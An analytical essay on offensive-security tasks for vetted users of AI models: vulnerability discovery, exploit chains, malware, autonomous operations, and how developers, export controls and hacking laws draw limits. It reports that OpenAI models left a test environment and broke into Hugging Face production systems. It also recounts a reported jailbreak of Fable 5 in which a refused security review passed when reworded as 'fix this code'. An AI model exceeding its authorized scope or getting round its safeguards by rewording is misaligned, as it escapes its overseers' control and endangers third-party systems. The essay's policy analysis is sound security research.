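# Which offensive-security tasks AI developers should unlock for vetted users, and which they should withhold from everyone

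## The five kinds of offensive-security work

Offensive security is the practice of attacking computer systems to find their weaknesses. Companies hire penetration testers to break into their networks and report how they got in. Larger organizations also run red teams, which imitate a particular adversary to test whether anyone notices the attack. Criminals and intelligence services use much the same skills without permission. AI models can now do part of this work, so their developers have to decide which requests a model should fulfil, and for whom. Several developers check the identity and security work of certain people and organizations, then let these vetted users do things with a model that the general public can't. Whether a developer should unlock a task for them depends on how much it helps defenders and how much it helps intruders.

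An intruder would carry out the tasks in roughly this order: find a flaw, prove that it is real, turn it into an attack that works against a defended machine, write the software to run there afterwards, and conduct the whole intrusion. A case from the summer of 2026 shows the boundaries between them. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model it had trained for security work, to examine V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the JavaScript code in web pages. The model found two previously unknown flaws that an attacker could use together. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) made the findings public on 10 August. Google had already fixed one of the flaws in the Chrome update of 16 July. The Chrome release note, which the security company Mondoo (2026) reproduces, dates OpenAI's report to 6 July.

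### Vulnerability discovery

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what the system should forbid. Discovery means finding such flaws, without necessarily showing that anyone can use them. An attack also requires exploit development, which means using a known vulnerability to make the software do something unauthorized. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research organization Epoch AI, treats the two as separate skills.

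Software makers do most of the legitimate discovery work themselves, and independent researchers do much of the rest, often for a reward. Google's Chrome 151 release note (2026) lists 370 security fixes, crediting the great majority to Google's own staff and a minority to outsiders, one of whom earned $36,000. Discovery produces a report of where the flaw is, why it is a flaw and how bad it might be.

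In the V8 case, the optimizing compiler turns a page's JavaScript into fast machine code while the page is running. Discovery ended with the observation that, under certain conditions, this compiler left out a safety check, and a program could then reach memory that did not belong to it. Until Google knew about it, this was a zero-day, a flaw the maintainer has had no chance to fix. Someone with only that observation would still have had to show that a web page could trigger the error and that the error could be put to use. Many suspected flaws fail at this point. Epoch AI counts one real vulnerability of low severity and four false positives in the findings from Anthropic's model Mythos Preview that went to the maintainers of curl, a heavily audited library for transferring data.

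### Proof-of-concept exploits

A proof of concept is the minimum code needed to show that a vulnerability is real, and researchers usually run it in a test environment. They attach it to their reports so that the maintainer can reproduce the problem. Defenders use it to rule out false alarms and, later, to check that a patch works. Epoch AI attributes Mythos Preview's low rate of false positives partly to its skill with exploits, since a working exploit confirms that a suspected flaw is real.

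The demonstration is often just a crash. CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 historical vulnerabilities, counts a success when the model's code crashes the vulnerable program but not the patched version. A crash is enough to get a bug fixed, but it is of little use to an intruder.

OpenAI's researchers validated the V8 findings before sending them to Google. For the first flaw, they confirmed that a web page could make V8 read and overwrite memory out of bounds. MITRE's *CVE-2026-15903* (2026), the flaw's public entry in the international catalogue of vulnerabilities, rates its severity at 8.8 out of 10 and describes the effect as running arbitrary code "inside a sandbox". One flaw was not enough because the code would still be confined to that sandbox.

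### Weaponized exploit chains

A sandbox isolates misbehaving code from the rest of the machine. Chrome has two on this route. The V8 heap sandbox encloses the memory where V8 keeps a page's objects. The browser sandbox surrounds it and separates the whole process that handles the page from the rest of the computer. *Sandboxing V8*, a set of Google slides by Samuel Groß, lists three things an attacker needs: a V8 vulnerability, an escape from the V8 sandbox and an escape from the browser sandbox.

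Google built the heap sandbox because its engineers do not expect to rid V8 of serious flaws. All the Chrome exploits caught in real use between 2021 and 2023 began with memory corruption in the process that handles the page, and the V8 team traced 60% of those to V8. The team therefore assumed that an attacker can already read and write anything inside the sandbox, and designed it to stop the damage from spreading. An attacker with only the compiler flaw would have been confined to the sandbox. The second flaw that GPT-5.6-Cyber found provides a way out, and the two together would let an attacker run code of their choosing in the page's process. OpenAI's diagram of the case shows the browser sandbox as a later stage that the attack has not yet reached. The announcement gives a catalogue number only for the compiler flaw, and *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber model as AI cyber breaches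 surge* (Shivam, 2026) reports that Google fixed one of the two.

A weaponized exploit chain is a set of exploits combined and made reliable enough to take over a real, defended target. Red teams build these chains for authorized engagements, and researchers build them to claim the largest rewards. Chains can also help defenders decide which minor bugs to fix first. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, which tried Mythos Preview, reported that the model helped them do this by combining minor bugs into serious exploits.

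For comparison, the security company XBOW built a complete Chrome chain in six days with OpenAI's general model GPT-5.6 Sol. *Un AI a ajutat cercetătorii să „spargă” Chrome în șase zile*, a Playtech article citing The Register, puts the cost of the models at about $40,000. The chain used three previously unknown flaws, one for each barrier on Groß's list, and let a web page open Calculator on a Windows computer. People chose the targets, supplied context, checked the model's conclusions and decided which flaws to combine. XBOW reported everything to Google, which paid $250,000. XBOW knows of no use of the chain against real users.

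OpenAI's pair stops one barrier short of that, because an attacker would still need a way through the browser sandbox. The attacker would also have to make the full attack work on machines they had never seen, and lure a victim to the malicious page, since the catalogue entry marks user interaction as required. After the July update, the victim would also have to be someone who had not installed it. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, listed exploitation of the compiler flaw as "none" in its 23 July assessment.

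### Malware development

Malware is software built to act against the owner of the machine it runs on. An intruder uses an exploit to get into a machine, then uses malware for purposes such as encrypting files for ransom, copying passwords, or controlling the machine remotely. Remote control depends on command and control, the servers and channels through which an operator directs compromised machines.

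Red teams write malware too. They use remote-control programs, called implants, to test whether an organization's detection tools and staff notice an intruder who has already got in. A much larger group of defenders does a different job, reverse engineering, which means taking existing malware apart to learn what it does. Anthropic's post on the safeguards of its model Claude Fable 5 lists malware reverse engineering as benign and writing, improving or debugging malware as prohibited.

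Someone who has built an implant still needs a way to get it onto a target's machine, a place to run the servers that control it, and a way to avoid detection. A stolen password or a deceived employee is often enough to get in without an exploit, so this task doesn't depend on the earlier ones as an exploit chain depends on the flaws it combines. Nobody needed malware in the V8 case. OpenAI's report to Google was complete without it, and XBOW's demonstration launched Calculator where an attacker would have run spyware.

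### Autonomous operations against live targets

An autonomous operation is a multi-stage intrusion that an AI agent plans and carries out with little human direction. An agent is a model that can use tools and act on its own results. A live target is a system in real use, not a copy or a test range. Security firms can legitimately use agents to run penetration tests across a client's whole network, with the client's permission, more often and more cheaply than people could.

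The earlier tasks produce a report or a piece of code that someone can examine before it is used, while an autonomous operation takes actions on someone's computers. Once it has succeeded, an attacker needs little more than a use for the access. To attack through Chrome, the agent would have to choose its victims, get them to open the page, escape both sandboxes, install an implant and move through the victims' networks, correcting its own mistakes along the way, which takes much more than skill with exploits. The system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI's safety report on that family of models, says that the two strongest models could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits but failed in testing to carry out end-to-end attacks on hardened targets by themselves. That result covers one generation of models and doesn't show what later ones can do.

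### Where the boundaries blur

A developer who wanted to allow proofs of concept and refuse weapons would have to draw a line between them, but there is no clear point in the work where one becomes the other. ExploitBench, a benchmark built from 41 real V8 vulnerabilities, scores a model on a ladder of 16 capabilities, the highest of which is running arbitrary code. A researcher may stop at any of these and call the result a proof of concept, and someone else can develop the same code further. Reliability is also a matter of degree. An exploit that works one time in ten on a test machine is a demonstration, and each improvement brings it closer to a weapon.

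Patches also blur the line, because attackers can use them to find flaws. Chromium, Chrome's code base, is open source, so anyone can compare the old and new code to see where a flaw was, and users who have not yet updated remain exposed to it. To allow for this, Google may restrict details of a bug until most users have the fix, and for longer if other projects depend on the same faulty library, according to its release notes. The July update was to reach users over "the coming days/weeks", so an attacker who worked quickly would have had that long to exploit the flaws it fixed. Anthropic gives this danger as its reason for blocking the automatic generation of exploits in Fable 5 while leaving much vulnerability finding open. ThaiCERT's *Chrome Releases Patch for Multiple Critical Memory Safety Vulnerabilities* cites Google as having fixed more than 1,400 Chrome flaws since April 2026, and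 attackers can study each of those fixes in the same way.

A red team's malware may have the same code as a real attacker's. The red team's implant hides from security software, takes commands from a remote server and sends data out because it imitates an adversary that does these things, and it is malware by any technical definition. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of what it prohibits, such as defense evasion and data exfiltration. The implant is legitimate because the red team has an agreement with the organization it attacks, but that agreement can't be seen in the code.

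### Authorization

Authorization is permission from a system's owner to test it, with limits on what the tester may touch and do. A contract for a penetration test usually names the systems, the dates and the actions that are off limits. A bug bounty, a standing offer to pay for reports of flaws, extends similar permission to anyone who follows its rules. Anthropic says context separates legitimate from harmful uses of exploit development, privilege escalation and the other routine steps of a penetration test: "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?"

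The owner's permission matters more for some tasks than for others. A researcher can read V8's public source code and test Chrome on their own laptop without touching anyone else's machine. An operation against a live target always affects someone's system, and without the owner's permission it is an intrusion, even if the motive is good.

Very little of this reaches the model, which receives the text of a request, perhaps some files, and the output of any tools it runs. OpenAI published one of its test requests, a single instruction to write a Mac tool that gets past the prompts guarding stored passwords and decrypts the browser's cookies. A red team testing a client's laptop and a thief with a stolen one could both send that request in the same words. Either could add that the work is authorized, and the model has no independent way to check a contract or confirm who owns the target.

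Agents add a further problem because they may take unauthorized steps while carrying out an authorized task. In July 2026, OpenAI models left their test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI now advises its security customers to specify which systems and actions are authorized, and to enforce those limits through permission settings that restrict what an agent can reach. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* also presents a model trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. Both measures can help keep an agent within set limits, but neither shows whether the user had permission to begin with.

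### Where a developer can set a limit

In refusal training, the developer trains the model to decline certain requests, and this trained behavior stays with the model wherever it is used. The drawback is that it applies to every user. To have the model help a vetted penetration tester but refuse a stranger, the developer must train a second version or teach the model to weigh claims it cannot check.

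Classifiers are separate AI systems that read the requests sent to a model and the model's answers, and block forbidden kinds. A developer can tighten them, loosen them or switch them off for a particular customer without retraining anything. Anthropic's classifiers block a band of probably harmless requests, which it calls a "safety margin", in order to catch more of the dangerous ones, and it made this band wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Such caution can also hinder legitimate work, and Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have met high refusal rates across the leading models.

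Access tiers apply to the person and set which security tasks a vetted user can do with a model. The developer assigns a tier after checking the user's identity and the nature of their work. Authorization can affect the decision only at this layer. A tier takes effect only by changing one of the other two layers, either by relaxing the classifiers or by giving the user a model with different refusal training.

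OpenAI's figures show how much depends on which layer changes. The company put a set of advanced requests, among them exploit chains and ways around authentication, to the same family of models under three arrangements:

| Arrangement | Refusal training | Screening of requests | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | Standard | On | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, lower vetted tier | Standard | Lifted | 2.0% |
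| GPT-5.6-Cyber, higher vetted tier | Retrained to refuse less | Tailored to the tier | 95.0% |

Lifting the screening alone made almost no difference to these requests, because the model still refused them. Retraining the model got it to answer nearly all of them. The test is OpenAI's own, and it measures only whether a model responds, not whether the response works. It also does not cover the everyday defensive requests for which OpenAI recommends the lower tier. For the riskiest work, it suggests that getting past the classifiers alone gains a vetted user very little.

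### Blocked and forbidden

A developer can block misuse with refusals and classifiers, or merely prohibit it in the terms of use. If misuse is only prohibited, the model still answers, and the user faces consequences only if monitoring detects the misuse and the developer closes the account or goes to court. OpenAI relies on both approaches for its vetted tiers. It checks identity and, since September 2026, has required individual users to use hardware security keys, which make an approved account harder to steal. It also restricts use to approved purposes and requires legal attestations, in which users vouch for their own conduct. A higher-tier user who has signed an attestation and asks for an exploit chain will most likely get one, and the attestation does not prevent them from using it on a system without permission.

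Developers block some acts that break no rule. Anthropic says it blocks a large fraction of low-risk requests that it would prefer to allow, purely as a margin for error. It is therefore hard to predict what a model will do from its developer's terms, or to infer what the developer considers wrong from the model's refusals.

Prohibitions and blocks also hold back different people. A prohibition deters a security firm, which could lose its reputation, contract and clients, but it does little to deter someone using a stolen account or a false identity. Only a block would stop that person, but because blocks act on the text of the request, they stop authorized testers too. OpenAI says the safeguards on GPT-5.6 are meant to make malicious use at scale harder while still allowing the daily work of securing systems. Safeguards could meet that aim even if a patient attacker occasionally succeeded.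 A developer might accept that risk for vulnerability discovery, because the software's maintainer can still learn of the flaw and fix it. An agent already operating inside a hospital's network leaves no such second chance, so a prohibition enforced only after the attack would come too late.

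## How to weigh defensive value against added risk

A developer deciding whether to unlock a task has to consider how much defenders need it, how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how severe and lasting the harm would be, and whether the system owner's permission separates good use from bad. Whether the damage can be repaired is not enough to decide the matter, because defenders may badly need help with a dangerous task, and a task that looks harmless may give an attacker the only thing they lacked.

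Almost any offensive skill is useful to some defender, so the developer has to ask whether that defender needs the model's help. This depends on what the defender would be unable to do if the model refused, and whether something less dangerous would do the same job.

Criminal law provides a rough ranking of severity. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Computer Misuse Act*, its guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, lists maximum sentences of two years in prison for unauthorized access and ten for impairing a computer. Causing or risking serious damage carries up to fourteen years, or life if the act seriously endangers human welfare or national security. Reversibility needs separate consideration, because a stolen password can be as serious as a wiped disk but is much easier to replace.

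Permission almost perfectly separates a legitimate penetration test from an attack, because the same steps without permission are a crime. It is a less reliable test for exploits. A tester may have permission to use an exploit against one client, but the code also works against everyone else who runs the same software, and it still exists after the contract ends.

In July 2026, when Anthropic explained the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, it combined need and harm in a single principle. The tasks it prohibits outright offer attackers far more than they offer defenders. A task can be prohibited because it has little direct defensive benefit, is overtly criminal, or contributes to a very high degree of harm. Any one of these is enough, so even a task that defenders perform every week can be prohibited.

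Anthropic also considers how often these tasks appear in real attacks, and counts frequent use against them. Frequent use shows that attackers want a capability, but also that many of them already have it, in which case a model may add little. The asymmetry principle is a reasonable first way to sort tasks, but it needs a separate estimate of what the model adds.

### Marginal uplift

Marginal uplift is what a model adds to an attacker's ability beyond the tools and models the attacker already has. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreaks, which are prompting techniques that get a model past its safeguards, includes a way to grade it. The same reasoning applies to deciding what vetted users may do, although the scale was not made for that purpose.

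Anthropic scores a jailbreak's "capability gain" from 0 to 4 by comparing it with resources such as scanners, public exploit frameworks and other publicly available models. A jailbreak gets the top score if it produces work at the level of a domain expert, or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused. The score falls if much of the output is wrong, because the attacker must then supply the judgment that the model was supposed to replace. If the gain is zero, the scoring stops and the finding is classed as informational, however alarming the output looks.

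The risk a model adds depends on what other tools can already do. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a critical flaw in Log4j, a logging library that a vast number of Java programs use. If someone had jailbroken a model in December 2021 and used it to find the flaw when no other tool could, that would have been a serious incident. A jailbroken model that found the same flaw today would add no risk, because the flaw is public and every scanner detects it.

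A task's uplift therefore changes as other tools improve, and developers need to review their access rules as this happens. The example is also an easy case because it involves only finding the flaw. A model that could locate machines still running the old library and break into them would give an attacker something a scanner's warning does not.

Another weakness of measuring against rivals is that if every developer includes the others' models in its baseline, each can truthfully claim that its own release adds little, even though the releases together add a great deal. The baseline also depends on the attacker. An intelligence service with its own exploit writers may gain nothing from a model that would greatly help a small criminal group. A developer therefore has to decide which attackers it is worried about before it can estimate uplift.

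### A break-even model

A simple calculation shows how these considerations interact. Suppose a developer unlocks a task for a group of vetted users, and a share *p* of their accounts are misused, either by dishonest users or by thieves. Each honest user produces a benefit *b*. Access raises each abuser's chance of a successful attack by *u*, the marginal uplift, and a successful attack does harm *h*, measured in the same units as *b*.

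The expected benefit per user is (1 − *p*)*b*, and the expected harm is *puh*. Unlocking pays while the benefit is larger, which rearranges to:

*p* < *b* / (*b* + *uh*)

The figures below are invented, and only the comparisons between them matter.

| Invented case | *b* | *u* | *h* | Unlocking pays while *p* is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A task that defenders use often | 1 | 0.02 | 2,000 | about 2.4% |
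| Writing ransomware | 0.01 | 0.02 | 20,000 | about 0.0025% |
| The first task, once attackers have rival tools | 1 | 0.002 | 2,000 | 20% |
| The same, if rival tools help defenders equally | 0.1 | 0.002 | 2,000 | about 2.4% |

In the first case, the developer can tolerate about one abuser in 41 users, which a serious identity check might achieve. For ransomware, it can tolerate only one in about 40,000, so a program with 10,000 members would do more harm than good if a single member abused it. The harm from ransomware is ten times greater than in the first case, and the benefit is a hundred times smaller. The lack of defensive need is therefore a stronger reason to withhold ransomware than the severity of the attack.

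Rival tools raise the limit in the third case because the attacker could do most of the damage anyway. Developers sometimes overlook that *b* should also be a marginal quantity, since an honest user with a good alternative loses less when the model refuses. If the alternatives cut the benefit as much as the uplift, the limit returns to its original value, as the last row shows. Attackers' ability to get help elsewhere is therefore a good reason to unlock a task only if defenders can't get it elsewhere as easily.

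Vetting lowers *p*, the share of access that is abused, but does not change the limit. Monitoring can lower *u* if the developer closes an abuser's account before the attack succeeds. An authorization check also lowers *p* if it can distinguish permitted work from intrusion.

The model treats *h* as an average, which hides rare catastrophic losses. An average of 2,000 could mean that every successful attack causes a loss of 2,000, or that 999 in 1,000 cause no loss and the last causes a loss of two million. The formula gives the same limit for both. A developer might reasonably refuse access in the second case, especially as it would learn very little about the one disastrous attack from years of uneventful access.

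A comparison of defensive value and added risk also has to account for timing. When a vetted user finds a flaw, the benefit comes only after the maintainer writes a patch and people install it, while an abuser can attack at once. Where patching is slow, the harm comes before the benefit, some of which never arrives.

*p* also isn't really a constant. Adding a powerful task to a tier makes stolen accounts more valuable, which attracts the people vetting is meant to exclude. Abusers can also copy and sell what they make, and many attackers who never had access to the model may use a single leaked exploit. Finally, the developer can't observe *p* directly, because a careful abuser looks like an honest customer. The formula is therefore more useful for ranking tasks than for deciding whether to approve a particular one.

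### The case for disclosing vulnerabilities

Of the five tasks, vulnerability discovery has the oldest and most developed justification. Security researchers have long held that finding flaws and disclosing them responsibly does more good than harm, because defenders gain more from knowing what to fix than attackers gain from the same report. One patch protects everyone who installs it, while an attacker still has to turn the report into a working exploit. Anthropic accepts this argument and notes that the US government has called responsible disclosure "clearly in the national interest" in the vast majority of cases.

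The argument depends on how soon someone else would have found the flaw. Disclosure helps prevent attacks if attackers were about to find the flaw themselves, but it creates a new danger if nobody else would have found it for years. That danger lasts until users have updated, because attackers can work from both the public report and the patch, and it does not end on devices that no longer receive updates.

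Anthropic applies the idea of uplift here. It considers it beneficial for Fable 5 to find and fix flaws that many widely available models can find, and it tries to block the discovery of complex flaws that no other model could find. This is sensible for the general public, but it withholds the model's help where defenders have the most to gain from a head start. Attackers will be able to find those flaws too once openly downloadable models catch up. For a vetted user who reports flaws to the maintainer, the defensive value may therefore outweigh the added risk.

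A ban on discovering flaws is also hard to combine with permission to repair them, because whoever repairs a flaw has to find it first. Willison (2026) quotes an Atlantic passage about a White House report on a jailbreak of Fable 5. Anthropic had shown the report to Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and said that Anthropic was not paying her. According to Moussouris, the testers gave the model deliberately insecure code. It refused to review the code for security issues but complied when they asked it to "fix this code", and some manual steps followed. She described what the White House had called a jailbreak as "the model working as intended" for defense.

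### Whether defenders need working exploits

The argument for disclosure covers reports, but it does not settle whether defenders also need exploit code. The practical case for such code appears in The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, which describes government proposals from May 2026 that would require researchers to stop as soon as they identified a vulnerability, before confirming that it was real or finding out how serious it was. Security professionals replied that this would make a report nearly worthless, because system owners routinely demand proof before they act.

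However, proving a flaw doesn't always require an exploit. For memory errors, a crash is often enough, and a crash test like CyberGym's also shows whether a patch stops the same input from causing a crash. But many flaws don't cause crashes. If a website lets one customer read another's records, the only convincing demonstration is to read a record, preferably one the tester has planted. A rule that allowed only crashes would therefore work fairly well for browsers but badly for web applications.

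Severity is harder to show, because a crash may be a nuisance or the first step toward taking over the machine. But the evidence can be far less than a complete attack. The public entry for the V8 compiler flaw lists it as severe based only on what it allows inside the sandbox.

The best argument for going further is that it helps defenders rank fixes. Crash-testing each bug separately would miss the combinations of minor bugs that helped Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks set their priorities. However, the evidence comes from the companies' own accounts, which don't compare the method with simpler ones, such as checking which bugs an outsider can reach. Ranking also has little value for a team with enough people to write and install every fix within a week.

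The case for letting vetted users write proofs of concept is strong. The case for full exploit chains is narrower and applies mainly to organizations with more flaws than they can fix and to red teams that need to test a whole defense. Both groups can usually work on systems they own or have permission to test, so they don't normally need an exploit that works reliably on machines its author has never seen, which is what attackers need most.

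### Export controls on intrusion software

Governments faced the same sorting problem long before AI models could write exploits. *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018) recounts how the Arab Spring revealed that repressive governments were using Western commercial software to spy on dissidents. In 2013, Britain and France persuaded the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement to add "intrusion software" to its lists. The arrangement, which had 41 member countries at the time, coordinates export controls on arms and dual-use goods. It can't bind its members, and a control requires the seller to get a license but doesn't ban the sale.

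The members defined intrusion software as software specially designed or modified to avoid detection or defeat protective measures, and to either extract data or make a program run instructions from outside. They controlled the products that generate, deliver or operate this software and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself. They meant to restrict companies that sold spying kits to governments without restricting individual exploits.

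Security companies thought the control was far too broad. When the US Commerce Department proposed its version of the control in 2015, it said commercial penetration-testing products would need licenses, and potentially any exploit sent abroad would too. Symantec, FireEye and others objected that the definition also covered ordinary protective software, which alters how a system runs to protect it. Hinck explains that the control on development technology would have covered proofs of concept, which researchers send across borders whenever the maintainer is in another country. The department withdrew the proposal after receiving many hostile comments.

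The United States then tried to change the international text, failing in December 2016 and succeeding a year later. The control had covered software that operates or communicates with intrusion software, and the members narrowed it to software for command and control. They also exempted development technology that people share for vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response. Moussouris, a technical adviser to the US delegation, wrote in The Hill that the negotiators wanted to prevent unintended consequences, especially any that would disrupt internet defenses. Virus Bulletin's *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement* (2017) welcomed the change because the earlier wording could have seriously hindered defenders who dismantle botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. Those defenders need to share the criminals' command-and-control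 tools.

The export rules that the United States eventually adopted control software specially designed to generate, deliver or direct intrusion software, as well as technical knowledge for developing intrusion software. They do not control the exploit itself, according to *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. A researcher can therefore send exploit code to a foreign vendor without a license, though separate rules may apply to military exploits. The technical knowledge is exempt when it is shared with someone responsible for fixing the flaw, for the purpose of fixing it. Sharing it for general research doesn't qualify, although work intended for publication may be exempt on other grounds.

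BIS also considers who receives an item and whether the owner of the target system has authorized its use. Banks, insurers and hospitals in most countries can receive controlled items without a license, but government bodies in certain listed countries can't, even for disclosure. The main exception does not apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item on a system without its owner's authorization. For training courses, BIS considers who the students are, why they are learning, what they receive and what they will do with it. A course that teaches a team to find and fix its own weaknesses can qualify for the exemption, but one that teaches a foreign body to exploit a particular vulnerability for offensive operations does not.

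The Wassenaar controls thus started by restricting types of tools and became workable only when governments also took purpose, recipient and permission into account. BIS exempts exploits from its controls while Anthropic blocks a model from writing them, but BIS is considering a researcher with one finished exploit to hand over, whereas Anthropic is considering a system that could write any number on request. The closer parallel to such a system is software that generates intrusion software, which the export rules do control, but only if it was specially designed for that purpose.

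In 2026 the United States went further and applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Quartz (2026) reported that it had lifted them by July. Controlling a whole model is the least selective way to restrict by tool, since it covers everything the model can do, including translating a program into a safer language.

### Laws against hacking tools

Criminal law draws a similar line for people who make and supply such tools, as in Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's 2001 treaty on cybercrime. The treaty's *Explanatory Report* justifies this on the grounds that criminals' need for tools can create a black market, and that the law should be able to act at the source, before any break-in.

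The drafters of Article 6 debated dual-use tools at length. They rejected covering only tools designed exclusively for crime, because prosecutors would rarely have been able to prove that. They also rejected covering every tool and letting the user's intent decide. They settled on tools "designed or adapted primarily" for committing an offense, judged objectively, and expected this to exclude most dual-use products. A prosecution must also show that the person specifically intended the tool to be used for an offense, and it fails if the tool was made for authorized testing or for protecting a system.

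British law relies much more on the person's state of mind. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act makes it a crime to make, adapt or supply an "article", which can be any program or data, intending that someone use it for a computer offense. It is also a crime to supply an article believing that it is likely to be used that way, or to obtain one intending to use it or pass it on for such use. The article need not have been designed for crime, so an ordinary network scanner could qualify.

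The nature of the tool still matters as evidence. The Crown Prosecution Service tells prosecutors to consider whether someone developed it solely for unauthorized access, whether it is sold through legitimate channels and whether many people use it lawfully. Possession alone is no offense, and suspicion that a buyer might misuse the tool is not enough to convict the supplier. Prosecutors should also consider how much thought the supplier gave to who would receive the tool, for example whether it went to "a closed and vetted list of IT security professionals" or was posted openly. This is very close to the reasoning behind access tiers, but it treats vetting as evidence of the supplier's good faith, which is a lower standard than showing that the vetting works, so a supplier can be innocent under section 3A even after giving an intruder the tool.

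### Laws that protect the tester

Some countries protect certain security work instead of forbidding certain tools. Portugal's 2025 law, described in Computer Weekly's *CYBERUK ’26* (2026), sometimes protects useful security work done without the system owner's explicit permission. Researchers must act only to find vulnerabilities and must report them immediately. They lose the protection if they install malware or knock a service offline, and they have ten days after the problem is fixed to delete any data they obtained. The law draws its line by task, in much the same place as the ransomware calculation would.

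Under a May 2022 Justice Department policy, US prosecutors consider a person's purpose and conduct. As Bradbury describes in *Hacking the CFAA*, they should not charge people who access a computer in good faith to test, investigate or correct a flaw, provided those people avoid harming anyone and use what they learn mainly to improve security. The policy does not change the underlying statute.

Britain's proposed legal defense would protect only British nationals accredited by the UK Cyber Security Council, and only when they scan systems connected to the internet. The Record reports that about 300 people hold the accreditation, or 0.4% of the profession. They would have to carry out the tests themselves, and the proposals do not address whether work by an AI agent would count. Officials reportedly fear that a broader defense would give criminals legal cover. Supporters of reform answer that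 criminals face no such limits, and one told Computer Weekly that a law discouraging defenders from using AI widens the gap the government wants to close.

Jen Ellis, who advises the British government on cyber policy, objects to tying protection to certificates at all, because much security research takes place outside large organizations. Bug bounty hunters, academics and hobbyists account for a significant share of reported flaws. A developer that reserved its higher tiers for people with formal credentials would exclude many of these researchers. The break-even model would leave out this loss, because it includes only the benefit from admitted users.

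## Anthropic's rules

In August 2025, Anthropic added a section to its usage policy, which applies to everyone who uses its Claude models, forbidding attacks on computers and networks. The company continued to support work that strengthens security, such as looking for vulnerabilities with the system owner's consent. By April 2026, it was also automatically blocking some requests. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes being blocked after asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to look for interesting patterns in some new settings of the version-control program Git. According to Helton, Anthropic introduced its Cyber Verification Program when it released the model Opus 4.7. Security professionals can use the program to ask Anthropic to lift such blocks.

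### Two blocked categories on Opus and Sonnet

Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, a help article from July 2026, divides blocked requests into two categories. Prohibited use covers activities that are almost always carried out by attackers and have "little to no legitimate defensive application", such as writing ransomware and copying data out of a network in bulk (mass data exfiltration). High-risk dual use covers activities that defenders also need, such as exploiting vulnerabilities and developing offensive security tools.

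Anthropic blocked both categories by default, but defenders could apply to the Cyber Verification Program to unblock the second. The program was free, and Anthropic aimed to answer within two business days. Approval did not unblock prohibited use. According to the article, no "self-serve application" could unblock it, which leaves open whether a large customer could negotiate an exception.

In *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2 September 2026), Anthropic told one applicant that it had unblocked the uses described in the application. It gave basic penetration testing, red teaming and bug bounties as examples of dual-use work. It continued to block ransomware development, mass data exfiltration and command-and-control infrastructure. Under these terms, a red team could get the model's help with breaking in, but would have to build its control servers without it.

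### Four categories for a public model

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a more capable model that anyone can use. According to *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), it is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which a small group of vetted organizations can use with some safeguards lifted. When Fable 5's safeguards catch a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead.

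In July, Anthropic published the four categories of use that Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers should distinguish. Benign use includes secure coding, incident response and fixing known flaws, and Anthropic wants to allow all of it. Low-risk dual use includes scanning publicly accessible systems, but Anthropic blocks many of these requests as a safety margin. High-risk dual use covers ordinary penetration-testing steps, such as gaining extra privileges on a machine and moving between machines. Anthropic is blocking these until it has "better controls to limit access to known good actors". It also blocks prohibited use, without suggesting that better controls would change this.

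Vulnerability discovery spans three of the four categories. Fixing an already identified flaw is benign, finding one that other models or tools can find is low-risk, and finding a harder one is high-risk. Proofs of concept and weaponized exploit chains both fall under one high-risk entry, exploit development and weaponization, so Anthropic does not try to separate them on the public model. Malware development is prohibited.

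Anthropic's rules have no separate entry for autonomous operations. Anthropic classifies each step by what it does, regardless of how much the agent plans by itself. Most steps of an intrusion are high-risk, but an operation also involves prohibited use if it destroys data, exfiltrates stolen data or directs compromised machines through covert channels.

### High-uplift vulnerability finding

Anthropic calls the harder kind of discovery "high-uplift vulnerability finding", which covers only flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find. The same request can therefore change category when another developer releases a better model. The test is also hard to apply in advance, because nobody knows how difficult a flaw is to find until someone has found it. A classifier given only the request has to estimate the difficulty from the kind of code and the depth of analysis the user wants.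 A classifier given the answer has more evidence, but it would still need data on what rival models can do with the same code. Anthropic's post states the aim but doesn't explain how the classifiers measure difficulty.

By October, Anthropic was describing what all users may do in terms of ownership. That month's version of its help article, *Cyber Verification Program*, lists finding vulnerabilities in one's own source code among the tasks open to everyone. An ownership rule is easier for customers to understand, but the article does not explain whether the difficulty test still applies.

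### Prohibited items that defenders use

Anthropic gave two conflicting accounts of prohibited use in July. The help article for Opus and Sonnet describes prohibited activities as having almost no legitimate defensive use, but Anthropic acknowledged in the Fable 5 post that some, such as defense evasion, are regular defensive work. The second account is more accurate, because a red team that can't evade detection can test only whether its client would notice a careless intruder.

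Anthropic prohibited these items on Fable 5 anyway, under its asymmetry principle, and said that it might add or remove items over time. The principle is sound for a model that anyone can use. It is weaker when Anthropic knows who the user is, because nearly all the benefit of defense evasion goes to professional red teams, the people a vetting program would admit.

### Project Glasswing

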